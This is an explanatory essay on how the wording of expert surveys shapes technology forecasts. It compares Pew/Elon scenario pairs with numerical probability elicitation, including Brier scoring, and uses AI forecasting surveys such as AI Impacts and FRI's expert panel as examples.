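# How Either-Or Scenario Questions Distort Expert Technology Forecasts

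## Three ways to ask experts about the future

Expert surveys are a common source of forecasts about technology. Researchers ask people who build or study a technology what they expect by some future year, then publish the answers, which journalists and officials quote. The answers depend on the form of the question as well as on what the experts know. The same expert, with the same view of the future, will answer differently depending on whether she has to choose a scenario, give a number or write a paragraph.

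Some researchers write two opposite scenarios, ask each expert which is more likely, and report the split. Readers easily take that split for a forecast, though whether they should is disputed. Other researchers ask for probabilities, and others let experts write whatever they like. The choice of format matters a good deal for transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did, because there are no past cases to count and forecasts rely heavily on expert judgement.

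### One question in three forms

Suppose a survey team wants to know whether driverless taxis will displace human drivers in American cities by 2035. It could put the question to a hundred experts in any of these ways:

- "Which is likelier? (a) By 2035 driverless taxis carry most taxi passengers in American cities, and the streets are safer for it. (b) By 2035 driverless taxis are still a novelty in a few American cities, and the streets are no safer."
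- "What is the probability that driverless vehicles will carry more than half of all taxi passengers in American cities in 2035?"
- "How do you expect driverless vehicles to change travel in American cities by 2035, and why?"

Options (a) and (b) are scenarios. The *Annex I Glossary* of the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the pace of technological change. It adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or about how likely it is. A planner can use a scenario without believing it, for instance to find out whether a bus network would survive it. When the survey team asks which scenario is more likely, it is using scenarios to collect forecasts.

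A scenario pair is a set of two opposite scenarios from which the respondent must pick the more likely one. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University have used such pairs in surveys of internet experts and call them "tension pairs" (Pew Research Center, *The Impact of the Internet on Institutions in the Future*, 2010). The taxi pair is also a forced choice, a question with no middle, "neither" or "don't know" answer. An expert who thinks driverless taxis will take over without making the streets safer agrees with half of (a) and half of (b), but still has to tick one.

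The team gets back a vote share, the percentage of respondents who pick an option. If 62 of the hundred choose (a), the headline is likely to read "Most experts expect driverless taxis to take over by 2035". That is stronger than what the 62 said, because they only preferred one story to the only other one offered. Pew Research Center's *Many Tech Experts Say Digital Disruption Will Hurt Democracy* (2020), a news release, reports a real case with three options. In it, 49% of respondents thought technology would mostly weaken democracy by 2030, 33% thought it would mostly strengthen it, and 18% expected no significant change. "Many" is a fair description of 49%, but a reader who sees only the title will not learn that about half of the respondents chose one of the other two answers.

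Probability elicitation asks experts to state their credences as numbers. A person's credence in a proposition is how strongly she believes it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism*, 2011). When the question is about a date, researchers usually do this in one of two ways. They can name some years and ask how probable the event is by each of them, or they can name some probabilities, say 10%, 50% and 90%, and ask by which year the expert thinks the event has each chance of happening. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) call these forms "fixed-years" and "fixed-probabilities", and gave each to half of their respondents. In both forms, each expert supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, enough for the researchers to fit a curve of that person's expectations over time.

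The team gets a hundred probabilities from the simpler taxi question. The median might be 55%, with a quarter of the experts below 30% and a quarter above 75%. The headline will probably be "Experts see 55% chance of driverless majority", which keeps the uncertainty about the event but omits the disagreement among the experts. Readers can still find that disagreement in the data. Vote shares don't record how confident each expert was, because an expert who is nearly certain of (a) and one who barely leans towards it tick the same box.

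In open-ended canvassing, experts write their expectations in their own words. Some of the hundred will write about parking, some about drivers' wages, and a few may argue that private driverless cars will make taxis obsolete. Someone then has to read the replies and select from them. Researchers at Elon and Pew did this for Elon University's *Visions of the Internet in 2035*, a 108-page report based on replies from more than 400 technology specialists, officials and activists. They had asked what internet people would like to see, so the replies record hopes more than forecasts, and answers to open questions easily drift from one to the other. A headline from the taxi essays might be "Experts foresee safer streets, worry about jobs", which would not show how many experts foresaw safer streets or how confident they were. The researchers could count the essays that mention safety, but an expert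 who left it out may have had other things to write about.

### Who the experts are

In these headlines, "experts" usually means the experts who answered. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) defines a probability sample as one in which every member of a population has a known, positive chance of selection. Statisticians use those chances to reason from the sample to the population. They can't do this with an opt-in panel, because its members volunteered or accepted an invitation and were not drawn at random from a defined population. Bailey and Brick have mainly commercial web panels in mind, whose members answer for rewards, but the problem they describe, that participants select themselves, also applies to invited experts. For example, people with strong views on driverless taxis may be more willing to fill in a form about them.

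The usual margin of error measures chance variation in a random sample, so it doesn't apply when respondents weren't chosen at random. The American Association for Public Opinion Research calls such a margin misleading for opt-in samples, a judgement that Langer (2026) presented at the association's conference in *Opt-in Online Research*. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020), in *Digital Life 2020*, describe the results of the Pew and Elon surveys as "not projectable to any other population", so a figure of 62% refers only to the people who replied.

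Sampling and question format are separate choices, however. A team can put a scenario pair to a random sample or ask an opt-in panel for probabilities. Some surveys fall between random and opt-in sampling. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and whose address they could find. About 15% answered, so the respondents still selected themselves, though only from within that population.

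### Resolution and the Brier score

Checking the taxi experts' forecasts in 2036 would require resolution, which means deciding, by a rule fixed in advance, whether a forecast event happened. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post probabilities for future events, each question needs resolution criteria, which "spell out how and when a question will resolve" (*Question writing and submission guidelines*). For the taxi question, the team would have to settle which vehicles count as taxis, whether a car with a remote human supervisor is driverless, and whose passenger figures to use. For scenario (a), somebody would also have to judge whether the streets became safer and whether the taxis were the reason. Neither scenario comes true if the taxis take over but the streets stay as they were.

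After resolution, a scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The best known is the Brier score, which takes its name from a meteorologist at the United States Weather Bureau. For a yes-or-no event it is the squared distance between forecast and outcome:

(f − o)²

Here f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, while one who claims certainty scores either 0 or the maximum of 1. The original version, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), adds the squared distances for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.

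Squaring the error gives experts a reason to report what they believe. Take an expert whose real credence is 0.7. If she reports 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 1.0 to sound decisive, it is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. Any report other than 0.7 raises her expected penalty. Statisticians call a rule that favors honest reports in this way proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* contrasts it with a tempting rule that is not proper, which awards the forecaster the probability she gave to whatever happened. Higher scores are better under that rule, and the same expert would expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 for an honest report and 0.70 for a false claim of certainty. Brier had such exaggeration in mind when he wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

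A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. The average over many questions is better evidence, especially when compared with a simple benchmark. In Brier's illustration, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who couldn't tell one day from another and gave rain a probability of 0.3 every time would have averaged 0.21 on the yes-or-no version of the score. The forecasts in his table did better, averaging about 0.10.

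Votes and essays do not fit this formula. A scorer could enter the taxi panel's vote share, 0.62, as a probability, but none of the hundred experts stated that probability.

### Framing effects and other wording effects

A wording effect is any change in answers caused by how a question is worded. The better-known term, framing effect, strictly covers only cases where the information stays the same and its presentation changes. The standard example is from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They described a disease that threatened to kill 600 people and asked students to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain; the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this version, 72% chose the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths,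 and only 22% chose the certain option, now described as 400 people dying. Saving 200 of the 600 is the same outcome as losing 400, so the wording must account for the reversal.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls this equivalency framing and distinguishes it from emphasis framing, in which a speaker draws attention to one consideration instead of another. A headline about driverless taxis and road deaths and another about driverless taxis and unemployment would be an example of emphasis framing. Each raises a consideration the other omits, so a reader can respond differently to them without being inconsistent. Druckman accepts wording effects in surveys as equivalency framing, as long as the wordings are equivalent. In the 1970s, for example, roughly twice as many Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech as would "forbid"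 it, though most people would probably agree that the two are equivalent.

The literature on AI surveys uses the term "framing" more loosely. Grace and colleagues apply it to the difference between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions. This is close to the strict sense, because one question asks for a probability and the other for a date, but a consistent respondent's answers to both should lie on a single curve. They also apply it, with some hesitation, to the difference between asking when machines will outperform people at all tasks and asking when they will do so in all occupations. They acknowledge that these may not be the same event, in which case an expert can give different dates without being inconsistent. They even call two versions of a question "framings" when one merely adds an example, which gives respondents extra information. "Wording effect" is the safer name for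 all these differences because it leaves open whether respondents have made a mistake.

### Where the defenders part

Researchers who use scenario pairs argue that an awkward choice prompts experts to explain themselves, and that the explanations are more useful than the votes. Advocates of numerical forecasts, including Metaculus, say that a number shows how sure an expert is and lets others learn over time whose judgement to trust. Those who prefer open-ended questions think that fixed answers exclude possibilities that experts know of but the survey writer never considered.

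These positions are less opposed than they look, since a survey can ask for a vote, a number and a paragraph on the same page. Their defenders part on narrower questions:

- What does a vote share say about probability? Given a split of 62 to 38, a reader might conclude that (a) has a 62% chance, or only that its chance is better than even, or might refuse to conclude anything about its chance.
- How far do the options on offer change the judgement? If the team had added a third taxi scenario, or divided (b) into two, some experts might have come to a different view of (a) itself.
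- Do numerical questions escape the trouble, or does wording bend probabilities as much as it bends votes?
- How accurate have expert panels been, and does the record favour any format?

Accuracy is the hardest of these to assess for transformative AI, because the outcomes that matter most haven't happened yet, so nobody can score forecasts of them.

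## The case for scenario pairs

The Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts to choose between paired scenarios in two rounds of their "Future of the Internet" surveys, in 2009–10 and in 2011. They defend the forced choice as a way to prompt written explanations. Survey research and scenario planning offer other arguments for making people choose between opposites, but neither supports everything Pew and Elon did.

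### From telephone forecasts to tension pairs

The series grew out of a history project. In 2001 Lee Rainie, who directed Pew's research on the internet, suggested to Elon University that they repeat a study by Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist. For *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Pool and his students read official documents, speeches and marketing literature from around 1900 to learn how experts then expected the telephone to affect American life. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet III* recounts that Janna Anderson, a journalism professor at Elon, led a similar search for predictions about the early internet. It found more than 4,200, which about 1,000 people had made between 1990 and 1995.

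Pool studied forecasts that people had volunteered. In 2004, when Pew and Elon went back to the forecasters of the 1990s, they supplied the predictions and asked for reactions. Respondents could agree, disagree or "challenge" a prediction, which meant objecting to its thrust or its wording. Fox, Anderson and Rainie (2005) explain in *The Future of the Internet* that they had combined several ideas in some of the predictions. One such prediction was that by 2014 the internet would greatly enlarge people's social networks and thereby increase trust in society. Among respondents, 39% agreed, 20% disagreed and 27% challenged it, the largest share of challenges among the fourteen predictions. Many accepted that social networks would grow but doubted that trust would increase as a result.

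The second round had no "challenge" answer. Respondents agreed, disagreed or skipped the question, though they could still object in writing. The scenarios again bundled several claims under a single answer. In one, virtual reality would make most people in technologically advanced communities more productive by 2020, and would also leave many with serious addictions. It drew 56% agreement, but that figure doesn't show which part people agreed with. Anderson and Rainie (2006) acknowledge in *The Future of the Internet II* that the final answer was often a qualified "agree" or "disagree".

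The pairs arrived in the fourth round and were gone by the sixth:

| Round | Dates | Respondents | Form of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sept–Nov 2004 | 1,286 | Agree, disagree or challenge |
| 2 | Nov 2005–Apr 2006 | 742 | Agree or disagree with seven scenarios |
| 3 | Dec 2007–Mar 2008 | 1,196 | Agree or disagree with scenarios |
| 4 | Dec 2009–Jan 2010 | 895 | Ten scenario pairs |
| 5 | Aug–Oct 2011 | 1,021 | Eight scenario pairs |
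| 6 | Nov 2013–Jan 2014 | 2,551 | Eight questions, among them a yes-or-no item and an open one |
| 11 | July–Aug 2019 | 979 | Three-way choice, on democracy |

The sixth-round figure counts everyone who answered at least one question, while the 2019 figure counts only answers to the democracy question.

Pew and Elon explained the purpose of the pairs but gave no reason in their method statements for introducing or dropping them. The earlier results suggest a motive for introducing them. In the third round, 56% of the experts rejected a scenario in which social tolerance would advance significantly by 2020 (Anderson and Rainie, 2008, *The Future of the Internet III*). Some of those experts may have expected tolerance to decline and others may have expected no change, but "disagree" covered both. In a scenario pair, the second answer has its own text, so readers know at least what the experts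 who rejected the first scenario chose instead.

### The 2011 pair on young people

The best-documented pair is about young people who grow up constantly online. Anderson and Rainie (2012), in *Millennials will benefit and suffer due to their hyperconnected lives*, print both texts, each about as long as a short paragraph. Side by side, their claims are these:

| Subject | Positive scenario for 2020 | Negative scenario for 2020 |
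|---|---|---|
| Brains of multitasking teens and young adults | "Wired" differently from those of people over 35 | The same |
| Overall effect | "Helpful results" | "Baleful results" |
| Thinking | No notable cognitive shortcomings as they switch between tasks | No capacity for deep thinking |
| Knowledge | They learn more and are better at finding answers to deep questions, partly through online search | They do not retain information |
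| Attention | Not mentioned | Most of their energy goes on short messages, entertainment and distraction |
| Social skills | Not mentioned | They lack face-to-face skills |
| Dependence | Not mentioned | They rely on the internet and mobile devices in unhealthy ways |
| Summary | Changes in learning and cognition are generally positive | Changes in behaviour and cognition are generally negative |

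Respondents had to choose the statement they thought was more likely to be true. Of the 1,021 respondents, 55% chose the positive scenario, 42% chose the negative one, and 3% gave no answer.

The two texts are opposites more in tone than in logic. A teenager could be excellent at finding answers online and bad at conversation, which would make each scenario partly right. The positive text doesn't address the negative text's claims about social skills and dependence, so a vote for it doesn't show whether the expert rejected them.

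A different problem is that both texts assert that young people's brains will be "wired" differently, so an expert who doubted this had no accurate answer to give. Anderson and Rainie acknowledge that they did not offer this third possibility and that some respondents argued for it anyway. These respondents often wrote that patterns of thinking would change but the workings of the brain would not. Stephen Masiclat, a communications professor at Syracuse University, expected mostly negative effects but attributed them to weaker social incentives for deep engagement, not to any physical change in how people think. A reader who saw only the votes would suppose that 97% of the panel accepted the claim about wiring.

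Many who chose the positive scenario wrote that it was more their hope than their best guess, and others expected a mixture of the two scenarios. Anderson and Rainie conclude that the true result is "probably more like a 50-50 outcome" than 55 to 42. They give no count of the hopeful answers, so this is an impression. The positive side led by about 130 votes, so if some 66 of its roughly 560 voters (about 12%) really expected the negative outcome, their best guesses would have produced a tie.

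Someone who expects a mixture of both outcomes can still cast a meaningful vote. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, wrote that he had made the optimistic choice but thought that "both outcomes will happen". He leaned towards optimism on balance because he expected more of the world's population to have access to human knowledge. Since the scenarios described the overall effect, his vote recorded his view correctly. The misleading votes came from people who chose the future they wanted but expected the other one, and the totals do not separate those votes from votes like Varian's.

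### A prompt for explanations

Pew and Elon made the choices awkward on purpose. Anderson and Rainie write that the organisers left out any middle answer to encourage "a spirited and deeply considered written elaboration". The organisers also warned respondents in advance that they would probably find most of the pairs difficult, if not all of them, and that some might be impossible to decide, which they hoped would inspire people to explain themselves. Pew Research Center was blunter in its 2009–10 method statement, which put the emphasis on collecting observations about the internet's likely impact, "not on the respondents' choices from the pairs of predictive statements". By 2012, a note under the results described the exercise as "not a formal forecast".

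Disclaimers of this kind predate the scenario pairs. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* records that second-round respondents were told the predictions did not represent the organisers' "best guess" about the future. So Pew and Elon did not invent this defence after the votes caused trouble.

The format did produce explanations that were more informative than the votes. Kluth (2010), a writer for *The Economist* who took part in the fourth round, published his answers on his blog. One pair asked respondents to look back from 2020 and say whether the internet had been mostly a positive or mostly a negative force on their friendships, marriage and other relationships. Kluth voted "positive" but called the choice "a false dichotomy", writing that technology has no long-term effect on relationships because etiquette eventually catches up with each new device. On another pair,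 about whether Google makes people stupid, he voted that the internet enhances intelligence, then explained that people were getting better at analysis while handing memory over to machines. Anderson and Rainie (2010) printed that explanation in *The Future of the Internet*.

The pair about young people yielded similar material. The prompt beneath it asked for positives, negatives and "shades of grey", and for the skills that would be most valued in 2020. The panel split on whether the overall effect would be good, but its members gave what Anderson and Rainie call strong and consistent answers about skills, including cooperative problem-solving, searching well, judging the quality of information and the ability to concentrate. But those answers were to an open question, and experts might have given them just as readily without having to vote first.

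The sixth round gives rough evidence that experts write even when nobody makes them choose. Pew Research Center reports that 1,867 people answered an open question about what they expected the internet's most significant effects on humanity, good or bad, to be by 2025. A yes-or-no question in the same round, on whether sharing content online would become significantly harder by 2025, drew just over 1,400 answers. The topics differed, though, and the number of answers doesn't measure their quality. To find out whether the awkward choice helps, a team would have to give half a panel the scenario pair and the other half only the open prompt, then compare what they wrote.

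The yes-or-no question drew wishful votes too, so they are not unique to scenario pairs. Pew Research Center's *Net Threats* (2014) reports that 35% answered "yes" and 65% "no", and that some who answered "no" said this was their hope and not necessarily their prediction. Others wished they could choose "yes and no". Like the 2011 pair, the question set a welcome future against an unwelcome one, which makes it easy for people to vote for the future they want.

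### What happened to the votes

The February 2010 report put the votes in its headlines, which one would not expect if they were only a prompt. According to its subtitle, experts and stakeholders say "the Internet will enhance our intelligence – not make us stupid", and its first finding is that 76% chose that side of the Google pair. The statement that the choices were not the point comes a page later. To their credit, Anderson and Rainie note on the first page that many of the 61% who expected few restrictions on the flow of information online described their vote as a hope.

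The reports that followed moved further from what respondents had said. Elon University's press release, *The Internet packs a punch in the evolution of institutions* (2010), reported most experts as saying that "new tools for networking are transforming bureaucracies". In the report itself, Pew Research Center explains that many who picked the "change" option were unsure that drastic change would come by 2020 and expected the main effect later. In July, Anderson and Rainie (2010) opened *The future of social relations* by attributing to the experts the claim that the internet's social benefits "will far outweigh the negatives over the next decade". This claim was based on the relationships pair, where 85% chose "positive", including Kluth, who had objected to the pair and thought technology had no lasting effect on relationships. That option described the internet as "mostly" a positive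 force in the respondent's own social world. The report added "far" and extended the claim to society in general.

Journalists had little reason to be more careful than their source. CircleID's *Survey Says Internet Won't Make Us Stupid* (2010) at least qualified its headline in the first sentence by attributing the view to a majority of the 895 respondents. CMSWire wrote that "we find that Google will not make us stupid" and that reading, writing and knowledge sharing would improve. Diana (2010), in *Most See Internet As Positive Social Force*, began by stating that the internet would do more social good than harm over the next decade, according to the survey. Benton Institute's *Tech experts reflect on social media boom* (2010), a summary of the same July report, did better despite its brevity. It reported that most respondents saw both good and bad effects, and it presented the 85% as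 a figure about people's own social relations.

These few trade and policy sites aren't a sample of the press, but the pattern began with Pew and Elon's own summaries. Pew and Elon handled the 2011 pair better. They included both benefit and harm to young people in the report's title, called the panel "fairly evenly split" in the overview, and put the remark about 50-50 straight after the two texts. Somebody has to read all the explanations before making such a correction, and people who quote the number rarely include it.

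### Forced choice in survey research

Pollsters have a separate reason for offering two opposite statements. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence, or agreement bias. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed its effect in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). They told one group of Americans that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 60% agreed. A second group heard that social conditions are more to blame than individuals, and about 57% agreed. Chance determined who heard which statement, so the two groups should have held similar views, yet most people in each group agreed with the statement they heard. A third group had to choose between the two statements, and about 46% blamed individuals more.

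Pew's pollsters found a larger difference in their own experiment. About 55% of respondents agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, but only about 33% chose that statement when it was paired with one saying that good diplomacy is the best way. Agreement bias may not account for the whole gap, because the second version also reminded people of diplomacy. That reminder is a reason to use pairs, since people who hear only one statement may not think of the alternative.

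The early "Future of the Internet" rounds were open to this bias. In 2004, more respondents agreed than disagreed with twelve of the fourteen predictions. The panel may have been inclined to agree, or most of the predictions may have been plausible, and without reversed versions nobody can tell which. In the second round, more respondents agreed than disagreed with only four of the seven scenarios, so any inclination to agree can't have been overwhelming. Survey researchers have mostly found that agreement bias is stronger among people with less education, which suggests that a panel of engineers and academics has less of it to remove.

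A forced choice also makes people commit. Without a middle answer, an expert such as Varian has to decide which side outweighs the other, which tells readers more than "a bit of both" would. Only 3% of the panel declined to vote on the 2011 pair, while 15% to 20% left each of the 2004 predictions unanswered, though the surveys also differed in other ways. In the 2019 survey, 18% expected no significant change to democracy, an answer they could give only because Pew Research Center and Elon had added it by then. Experiments on middle options could test whether such people have a real leaning that a forced choice would bring out.

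The crime experiment supports a narrower format than the one Pew and Elon used. Schuman and Presser's two statements differ only on which of two causes deserves more blame, and neither describes a future that respondents might hope for. A similar pair might ask whether people under 35 will score higher or lower on a test of sustained attention in 2020 than people of the same age did in 2010. This format would still remove the temptation to agree with whatever comes first, and it would leave far less doubt about what the larger group believed.

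### Contrasting futures in scenario planning

Scenario planners write contrasting futures to prepare for them. The best-known case is the oil company Shell, where Pierre Wack led the work in the early 1970s. Wack argued in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985) that forecasts are often fairly accurate while the world changes little, but fail at major shifts, when companies need them most. Before the 1973 oil shock, his team gave managers a scenario in which oil-producing countries held back supply and prices jumped, so that the managers could think through their response.

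Pew and Elon borrowed from this tradition. Pew Research Center notes that the sources for their 2007–08 scenarios included reports from Global Business Network, a scenario-planning consultancy. Contrasting scenarios help planners spot decisions that make sense only if one future arrives. A school authority could read the two texts about young people and ask which of its plans would hold up in both worlds. Teaching pupils to judge the quality of online information probably would, and many of Pew and Elon's respondents recommended it. A plan to replace most classroom discussion with online work looks reasonable in the first world but reckless in the second.

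None of this requires a vote on which future is more likely. Peter Schwartz, a founder of Global Business Network, advised planners in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) not to assign probabilities to their scenarios, because doing so tempts people to take only the most probable one seriously. Publishing vote shares creates the same temptation. A head teacher who reads that most experts expect "helpful results" has less reason to prepare for the baleful ones, even though 42% of the panel chose them.

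## The case for numerical probabilities

Peter Schwartz wanted planners to leave probabilities off their scenarios. Advocates of numerical forecasts argue that anyone who acts on a view of the future already relies on probabilities and should state them. The best-known advocate is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies forecasting tournaments. Two organisations have applied this approach to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys a panel of experts about once a month, and AI Impacts, a Berkeley group, ran the survey of AI authors by Grace and colleagues.

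### What words leave out

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies concluded that a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, put the chance at about 65%, but learned in a chat with a State Department official that the official had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance. When Kent asked his colleagues what they understood by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner retell the story in the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015).

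Ten years later, a similar phrase may have done damage. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, recount that America's Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

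Vague wording also makes it hard to prove forecasters wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean anything from 10% to 90%, depending on context. A forecaster whose predicted event hasn't happened can also say that it almost did, or that it eventually will.

A scorer can mark a vote for one of two clearly worded scenarios right or wrong, which makes it harder for the expert to explain away a miss. But votes don't record confidence. With a hundred of an expert's votes, a scorer can count how many were right but can't check whether the events she considered 70% likely happened about 70% of the time.

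Tetlock's strongest evidence for scoring forecasts is what his team learned from it. Starting in 2011, a US intelligence research agency had five teams compete to forecast world events, and the lowest Brier scores won. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won the competition. It also randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions and found that training them to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%. Working in teams or prediction markets brought a similar gain over working alone. Improvements of that size would be hard to detect by counting right and wrong picks, and even harder to detect by reading essays.

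### What a score elicits, and what a prize for the winner elicits

The expert with a credence of 0.7 did best under the Brier score by reporting 0.7. A few lines of algebra show that the same holds for any credence. Suppose she believes that the event has probability p, and reports f. Her expected penalty is

p(f − 1)² + (1 − p)f²
= f² − 2pf + p
= (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) depends only on what she believes, so she can't change it by reporting something else. The term (f − p)² is zero if she reports p and positive otherwise. When she reported 1.0 instead of 0.7 earlier, this term added 0.3² = 0.09 to her penalty.

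Now suppose the survey team instead pays her 1 if the scenario she picks comes true, and exactly one of the two must come true. Picking (a) earns her p on average, and picking (b) earns her 1 − p. The advantage of (a) is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

This is positive whenever p is above one half. She will therefore pick (a) whether her credence is 0.51 or 0.99, and the team learns only whether her credence is above one half. If both scenarios could turn out false, as in the taxi pair, the team learns only which one she thinks is more likely.

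Different prizes would move the threshold. If a correct (b) paid three times as much as a correct (a), she would pick (a) only if p were greater than 3(1 − p), or above 0.75. Prediction markets rely on much the same idea. As Friedman and colleagues note, traders mainly show whether they think an event's probability is above or below the market price. Because the price moves as people trade, it can settle near a useful number, whereas a scenario vote resembles a market with its price fixed at 50%.

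A 50% chance is often the wrong threshold for a decision. For example, retraining taxi drivers now might cost a city $10 million but save it $40 million if driverless taxis take over. Retraining would then be worth the money if the chance of a takeover is above 25%. If most experts choose "still a novelty", the city council can't tell whether they put that chance at 10% or 40%.

### How the main AI surveys ask

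The two surveys use four main forms of numerical question:

| Form | Example | What each expert supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | How likely is the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years? | Three probabilities |
| Fixed probabilities | In how many years will the milestone have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance? | Three dates |
| Categories | How likely is each of five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad? | Five probabilities that add up to 100% |
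| Quantiles | What percentage of American work hours will generative AI assist in 2030? | A middle estimate, plus a low and a high one |

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part. Each estimated when AI would be able to do four tasks from a list of 39, which included folding laundry and building a payment website. Many also forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues define as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average of the respondents' probability curves gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, although asking for the probability by a given year produced later dates than asking for the year at which a given probability would be reached. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

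One survey question asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A vote between one good scenario and one bad one could have shown their optimism but not this worry.

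FRI started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and asks the same people five or six questions each month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the first three rounds in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In these rounds, 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy took part. The researchers invited people whom policymakers were likely to consult, then weighted the answers so that the respondents resembled the people first invited. For example, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those invited. Weighting removed this excess and left the main results unchanged.

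For comparison, LEAP also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Everyone gives reasons as well as numbers.

Asking the same people for probabilities more than once shows how much their views have changed. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists gave probabilities for how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53% among those who answered both times. Their average expected level rose only from 7.86 to 8.06. If FRI had only asked them to pick a level, opinion would have appeared to shift a lot, even though most had moved only a little.

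### Uncertainty and disagreement

If a panel's average probability is 50%, every expert might have said 50% because nobody can tell what will happen, or half might have said 10% and half 90% because the panel contains two confident camps. A scenario vote could split 50 to 50 in both cases, but the experts' individual probabilities would distinguish them. In the second case, readers should want to know what the camps disagree about.

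Probabilities allow a researcher to tell the two panels apart. If the average probability is m, the total variance of a yes-or-no forecast is m(1 − m), and it divides exactly into two parts:

m(1 − m) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across experts

The average of p(1 − p) measures how unsure the individual experts are, and the variance of p measures how far apart they are. For both panels, these add up to 0.25. When everyone says 50%, all of it is individual uncertainty. In the panel with the two camps, individual uncertainty accounts for 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and disagreement for the other 0.16.

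LEAP applies the same rule, the law of total variance, to quantities. Each expert gives a middle estimate, a low value that they think the true figure has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's three numbers and pool the distributions. Across all these questions, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement among them for 51%.

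The median forecast was that generative AI will assist 18% of American work hours in 2030. A quarter of the experts gave a middle estimate of 9% or less, and a quarter gave 30% or more. Disagreement among the experts accounted for 35% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 47% for 2030, so they differed more about 2030, even relative to their own uncertainty.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Variance depends heavily on extreme values, and the experts did not give the shape of their expectations below the low estimate or above the high one, so those parts come from the fitted curves. The figures support only a split of about half each, but that is enough to rule out both a panel of experts who are all uncertain in the same way and a panel made up only of confident experts who disagree with each other.

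### What the method needs

Forecasts can be scored reliably only if there is a clear rule for deciding what happened. LEAP gives its experts detailed resolution criteria and background data, but Murphy and colleagues still had to drop a question about AI in school lessons because forecasters read it in opposite ways. Where no reliable data will exist, FRI plans to wait until the date arrives and then ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value. The question can then be scored, but the score measures how well experts predict later expert opinion.

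AI Impacts' milestones are harder to check. The survey counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A demonstration would show that a task is feasible, but if no laboratory tries, outsiders can only guess whether one could have succeeded.

Honest reporting also depends on how the organisers pay. LEAP's experts receive $2,000 for a year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy. The algebra assumes that an expert wants the best expected score. A large prize for the top forecaster undermines that assumption, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, because someone who must beat everybody else may do better with an extreme guess. AI Impacts pays people for taking part, whatever they answer, so only their conscientiousness keeps them honest. For forecasts about 2040 and beyond, any reward for accuracy also comes too late to motivate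 anyone much.

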